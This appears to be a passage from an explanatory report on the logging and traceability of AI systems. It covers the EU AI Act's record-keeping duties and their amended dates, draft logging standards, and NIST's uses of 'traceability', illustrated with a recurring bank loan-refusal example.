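A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks and become part of many systems. Under Article 53, its provider must document how it trained and tested the model, the evaluation results, the main design choices, and where the data came from and how it was curated. It must give the authorities this documentation on request. It must also provide information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from documenting the model for the authorities and from informing companies that build on it, unless the model poses systemic risk.

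These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as the law firm Cooley notes. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text.

Article 53 covers datasets, processes and design choices, but does not require the provider to log what the model produces for each user. If a bank builds a loan system on a language model, the bank must make that system log its operation. Under Article 25(4), the bank and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply.

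### When the duties begin

Under the original Act, the logging duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble gives two reasons for the change: late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed to start the duties only after confirming that standards were available, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates. Because the dates are fixed, the logging duties can begin before the logging standard is finished.

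Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date must follow the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces a loan model in November 2027 and does not change its design might never have to meet Article 12 for it. Cooley lists 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities, but that date appears in the regulation's paragraph on older systems, so a new system for public authorities apparently has to comply from the ordinary date.

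Logging duties for products may also vary by sector. The Commission can limit several articles, including 12, 18, 19 and 21, where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. For machinery, it must add the AI requirements, including those on logs, to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

### The unfinished standard

In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had just reached its final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives the international document a 2026 date but still lists the European version as a final draft. On 28 May 2026, a companion European standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment.

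The European document matters more for compliance, because authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews such a standard against the Act, and the presumption applies once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it. Following ISO/IEC 24970 alone does not create this presumption. Smith describes the international standard as supplying the technical content and the European one as linking it to the Act.

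CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations responsible, have made an exception that lets them skip the final vote on a draft if national bodies respond positively. They can then deal with comments in the next edition. This may save months, but the first edition could contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out. Work on quality management is further ahead. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* that the British standards body had published EN 18286, which supports Article 17.

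VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, describes an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. Under that draft, systems would log events during routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, including when a person intervenes. Entries would include errors, failed operations, recovery steps, timestamps and, "where privacy permits", user identities. They would also link to design decisions and data flows, which would help supply the missing connection between the log and the technical documentation. But the draft sets no fixed format, so two compliant logs could look quite different.

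### The interaction-trace objection

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough to meet Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions. It contends that many serious failures happen in the interaction between the person and the system.

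Suppose a loan officer must confirm every refusal. The officer assumes that the data team has checked the applicant's payment history, and the data team assumes that the officer does this, so nobody checks it. The log accurately records the input, the score, the model version and the officer's confirmation, but it contains no sign of the misunderstanding.

The paper proposes a minimum record with six elements. At the bank, they might look like this:

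- *authority transitions*: when the case passed from the model to the officer
- *declared and observed role*: bank policy calls the score advice, but officers follow it almost every time
- *oversight checkpoints*: whether the officer carried out the required review
- *repair episodes*: someone noticed a mistake and tried to correct it
- *grounding signals*: signs that the officer understood what the system meant by "missed payment"
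- *final decision ownership*: the person answerable for the refusal.

The paper illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice its chatbot gave about bereavement fares. The case is a good example of unclear ownership, because the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It is weaker evidence about Article 12, because a customer service chatbot would not normally be high-risk. Neither example shows how often such failures occur.

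The objection reads too much into Article 12, which concerns the functioning of the system. The legislators included the names of the people checking a result in the list of logging requirements for biometric systems, but did not require them for loans or hiring. A provider could reply that its system log meets the requirement, although the log would be hard to defend under the first of the three purposes if it revealed nothing about a known risk in how staff use the system.

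The objection is much more persuasive for human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent staff. Neither article explicitly requires a record of each act of oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes this point more cautiously than the ICML paper and argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. The draft standard would help when an officer intervenes, but less so when an officer should have intervened and did not.

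A fuller record would intrude on staff as well as applicants. The bank would have to record how long each officer spends on a case, when they hesitate and whose advice they follow, and a manager could use the same data to monitor their pace. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs create privacy and surveillance risks. It proposes deriving separate views from one record of each action, so that each person sees only what they need. For example, the bank could show an auditor who had authority over a refusal without showing the applicant or the officer's manager the full record. This limits who can see the data, but the bank would still hold all of it, and a breach could expose it.

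A smaller record seems better for most decisions. If the bank logged who made the final decision, whether that person departed from the model's recommendation and why, it could answer the most important questions about oversight without timing its staff. It could keep fuller traces for disputed cases and a random sample, and delete those traces sooner.

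## What NIST means by traceability

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes voluntary guidance on AI. Its main AI publication is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. Congress instructed NIST to write the framework, but NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as voluntary. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in its policy database, calls it non-binding. A bank could still bind a supplier to the framework by writing it into a contract.

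NIST took its definition of "AI actors" from the OECD, but it doesn't always use "traceability" as the OECD does. It uses the word in several senses, some of them much older than its work on AI.

### Engineering and measurement

NIST's computer security glossary defines traceability as a "discernible association" between two or more items, such as a requirement, the part of the system that meets it and the test that checks it. The definition comes from a NIST publication on systems engineering, which took it from an international technical report.

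Suppose the bank requires its loan software to ignore payment records more than six years old. An engineer links that requirement to the code that checks the dates, and that code to a test. If the bank later changes the limit to five years, the engineer can follow the links to find what to rewrite and retest. These links could exist before the software scores any applicants. Traceability in the OECD's sense requires that someone be able to start from an output, such as the electrician's refusal, and work back. NIST's definition can include a link between a log entry and a model version, but it does not require one.

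NIST is also the national measurement institute of the United States. In measurement science, a result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty, connects it to a reference. For example, an inspector checks a grocer's scale with a test weight. A laboratory has compared that weight with a more accurate one, which was itself compared with a better one, and so on up to a national standard. Because each comparison has a known uncertainty, the inspector can work out how far the scale's reading might be from a true kilogram.

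A chain of calibrations helps to establish whether a number is right, whereas OECD traceability only establishes where it came from. The bank traced the electrician's 23% back to dataset version 7 without a gap, and the score was still wrong. The bank can't calibrate its model against a reference standard, because there is no applicant whose risk of default is known to be 23%. It can compare predicted and actual defaults across thousands of borrowers, but that tests the model as a whole rather than one person's score.

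NIST's AI glossary collects definitions without choosing an official one, so it could not settle which sense of traceability is official. In *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) report that they found at least one definition for each of 511 terms and at least two for 218 of them, with room for up to five per term. Their sources ranged from technical standards and textbooks to journalism and general dictionaries. Where a term had no written definition, they sometimes used the definition of a similar term. NIST's *Glossary* page, which offers the collection as a spreadsheet, states that the goal is to make people aware of the different meanings in use. A company that quotes a definition from the spreadsheet is therefore quoting the original source, not a NIST position.

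### "Traceability to human values"

NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk*, a draft of 15 October 2021 that contributed to the framework, summarises the OECD principles in four points. The first is "Traceability to human values", with the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity as examples.

In 2019 the OECD asked for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions as part of its safety principle. NIST instead included traceability in a list of values that resembles principle 1.2, which covers human rights, democratic values and fairness and does not mention traceability. NIST gave robustness, security and safety a separate point, but did not mention traceability there.

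The engineering sense may explain the phrase, but this is a guess because NIST does not explain its wording. In the same draft, NIST describes experts who "flow down" principles into technical requirements, and engineers who translate those requirements into measures of performance. At the bank, the value might be fairness, the requirement might be that employment status alone should not change a score by more than two percentage points, and the measure might be a test on pairs of made-up applicants. Someone could then trace the test back to fairness. The difference matters in practice because a bank could connect every test to a value and still not know where its training data came from.

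The draft covers much of what the OECD sentence describes, but under transparency. For NIST, transparency includes the data used in training and how decisions were made, who made them and when. NIST recommends a process that lets users find out what decisions people made throughout the lifecycle, what resources those people used, and why.

The draft also lists "Responsible and traceable" among the requirements of Executive Order 13960, the December 2020 order on the federal government's own use of AI. The list has separate items for "Transparent" and "Accountable", which suggests that traceability in the order means something different from either.

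NIST classed the OECD phrase and the one from the order as guiding principles, which it considers broad social values that nobody can measure consistently across domains. That may be true of traceability to human values, but it is a poor description of record-keeping, which a bank can measure by trying to trace a random sample of refusals.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

Traceability is not one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the finished framework. The closest is "accountable and transparent". According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's chapter on these characteristics, this characteristic covers design decisions, training data, the model's structure and intended uses, and how, when and by whom decisions about deployment and use were made. That includes most of the datasets, processes and decisions in the OECD sentence.

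NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information is available to the people who interact with a system, and says that accountability "presupposes transparency". By that standard, a bank that keeps full records but sends applicants one-line refusals would have traceable decisions but little accountability to those applicants. The bank would not have to disclose everything to be accountable, however, because NIST would tailor the information to each person's role and recognises the need to protect proprietary information.

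The framework's most specific advice on tracing is a single sentence about training data. NIST writes that maintaining the data's provenance and supporting the attribution of a system's decisions to subsets of the data can help with both transparency and accountability. Maintaining provenance means keeping records. Attribution means working out which training examples influenced a particular output, which usually takes experiments or calculation as well. For example, the bank could retrain version 4.2 without the borrowers who had taken payment holidays and see how far the electrician's score fell. This goes further than the OECD sentence, which covers the traceability of datasets but not measuring how much each part of a dataset contributed. NIST says only that such attribution can help, and does not explain how to do it.

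The rest of the framework contains many of the necessary records, spread over several lists. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the full document, the desired outcomes include:

- an inventory of AI systems
- documented roles and responsibilities for managing risk
- documentation of how the organisation collected and selected data
- records of test sets, metrics and testing tools
- monitoring of the system's behaviour in production.

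An inventory would have helped the bank find the three models affected by dataset version 7, but only if its entries listed the datasets. A bank could also monitor its overall refusal rate every day without keeping the input behind any one refusal. NIST says that its actions are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among the categories, so a company can truthfully say it uses the framework while keeping few of these records.

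The document also uses "traceable" in a sense close to the OECD's interest in decisions. NIST writes that when two characteristics conflict, measurement gives managers a "traceable basis" for deciding. Suppose the bank must choose between a simple scorecard and a more accurate model that staff find harder to explain. If it measures both and records the results, an auditor can later see what the managers knew when they chose. This record explains the choice of model, but it doesn't show what the model did on 4 March.

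In its advice on applying the framework, NIST recommends metrics for whether designers, developers and deployers "are open to inquiries". The OECD sentence is about being able to answer them. A bank that handled complaints courteously but kept no logs would do well on openness and still be unable to answer inquiries.

NIST is now revising the framework. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which is about record-keeping.

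### Traceability in the crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches the terms of one document with those of others. NIST's *Crosswalk* compares the framework's characteristics with the OECD Recommendation, the EU AI Act as then proposed, Executive Order 13960 and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It is labelled "Draft for Comment" and, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page, dates from 26 January 2023.

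The word "traceability" does not appear in the OECD column. NIST lists transparency, responsible disclosure and accountability beside "accountable and transparent". It also shortens the executive order's "Responsible and traceable" to "Responsible" and matches it with fairness. A company using the table to check its compliance with the OECD principles would find no reminder to keep traceable records.

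The column includes privacy, which has no OECD principle of its own, so NIST did not simply copy the OECD's headings. Even so, the omission looks more like an oversight than a rejection, since the framework covers many of the records. NIST also cautions that listing a crosswalk does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

### The 2025 and 2026 documentation drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a project to write "zero drafts", preliminary standards for outside bodies to develop further. NIST's clearest use of "traceability" in the OECD's sense is in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), an outline from that September that also covers models. In it, NIST advises organisations to document their work throughout the lifecycle, partly because this helps to create "traceability of the decision-making and design choices".

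Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, developed the outline into a full draft, which NIST published in July 2026 as NIST AI 300-1. They replaced that phrase with a statement that regular revision helps to compile decisions and design choices, though the change probably matters little. They kept a related point under accountability, that better-documented processes are typically "more traceable and attributable". The OECD has also placed traceability under accountability since 2024.

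NIST AI 300-1 is an initial public draft, with comments due by 16 September 2026. NIST plans to send the final version to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standardisation. Any resulting standard would be voluntary. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that "shall" in the draft indicates only what a document needs if its author wants to claim conformity.

The draft has two levels. The basic templates require only enough information to identify the dataset or model. A more detailed "default profile", which an organisation can choose to follow, adds these fields for tracing:

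| Field | What it records | Status in the default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version | Which iteration the document describes | Required if outsiders can access the dataset |
| Data sources | Where the data came from | Recommended |
| Data flows | Chain of custody from source to storage | Optional |
| Preprocessing | Cleaning, filtering and other changes | Recommended if there was any |
| Model version | Which release the document describes | Recommended if outsiders can access the model |
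| Model lineage | Earlier models it came from, and how | Optional |
| Training datasets | Documentation of each dataset used | Recommended |
| Cryptographic signatures | A check on the exact data or model | Optional |
| Change logs | Later changes, possibly with reasons | Optional |

If the bank filled in every field, an investigator could trace version 4.2 to dataset version 7 and find a description of the conversion script under preprocessing. The lineage field would show that version 4.3 came from version 4.2 and might have inherited the fault. But the profile does not require its recommended or optional fields, so the bank could leave out the lineage and still claim conformity.

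### What the templates leave out

The largest omission is the AI system as a whole. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes any software that processes its output. The model template therefore does not cover the bank's 20% threshold, although lowering it from 25% was one of the two reasons the bank refused the electrician.

The templates also have no place for a log of individual decisions. The fields on monitoring and performance after deployment describe how an organisation monitors its model and what it has found overall, so they would not contain the electrician's data or her score. The templates also lack a dedicated field for who approved a dataset and on what evidence. The nearest field covers who checked that the documentation was accurate, but accurate documentation can describe a faulty dataset.

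Some of these gaps exist because the draft is meant to inform the public. Amironesei and Dunietz tell organisations to omit private and proprietary information, and expect their internal documentation to be more thorough. They also suggest writing internal documents at project milestones, so that colleagues have a record they can later condense for publication. That record would be more useful to the bank's investigator than the published version.

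NIST deliberately excluded whole systems. It reported in 2025 that many people wanted system-level documentation, but judged that researchers had not studied it enough to standardise it. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, a US advocacy group, urged NIST to include clearer guidance on systems. The 2026 draft leaves this to future work. NIST's caution is reasonable for a system with dozens of interacting parts, but less convincing for a loan threshold, which is a single number with a date.

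An industry could fill part of the gap. Amironesei and Dunietz allow anyone to write a profile that adds fields or makes optional ones compulsory. For example, a group of banks could require model lineage and add a dated history of thresholds. The banks would still need to keep their decision logs separately, since nobody should publish an applicant's financial data.
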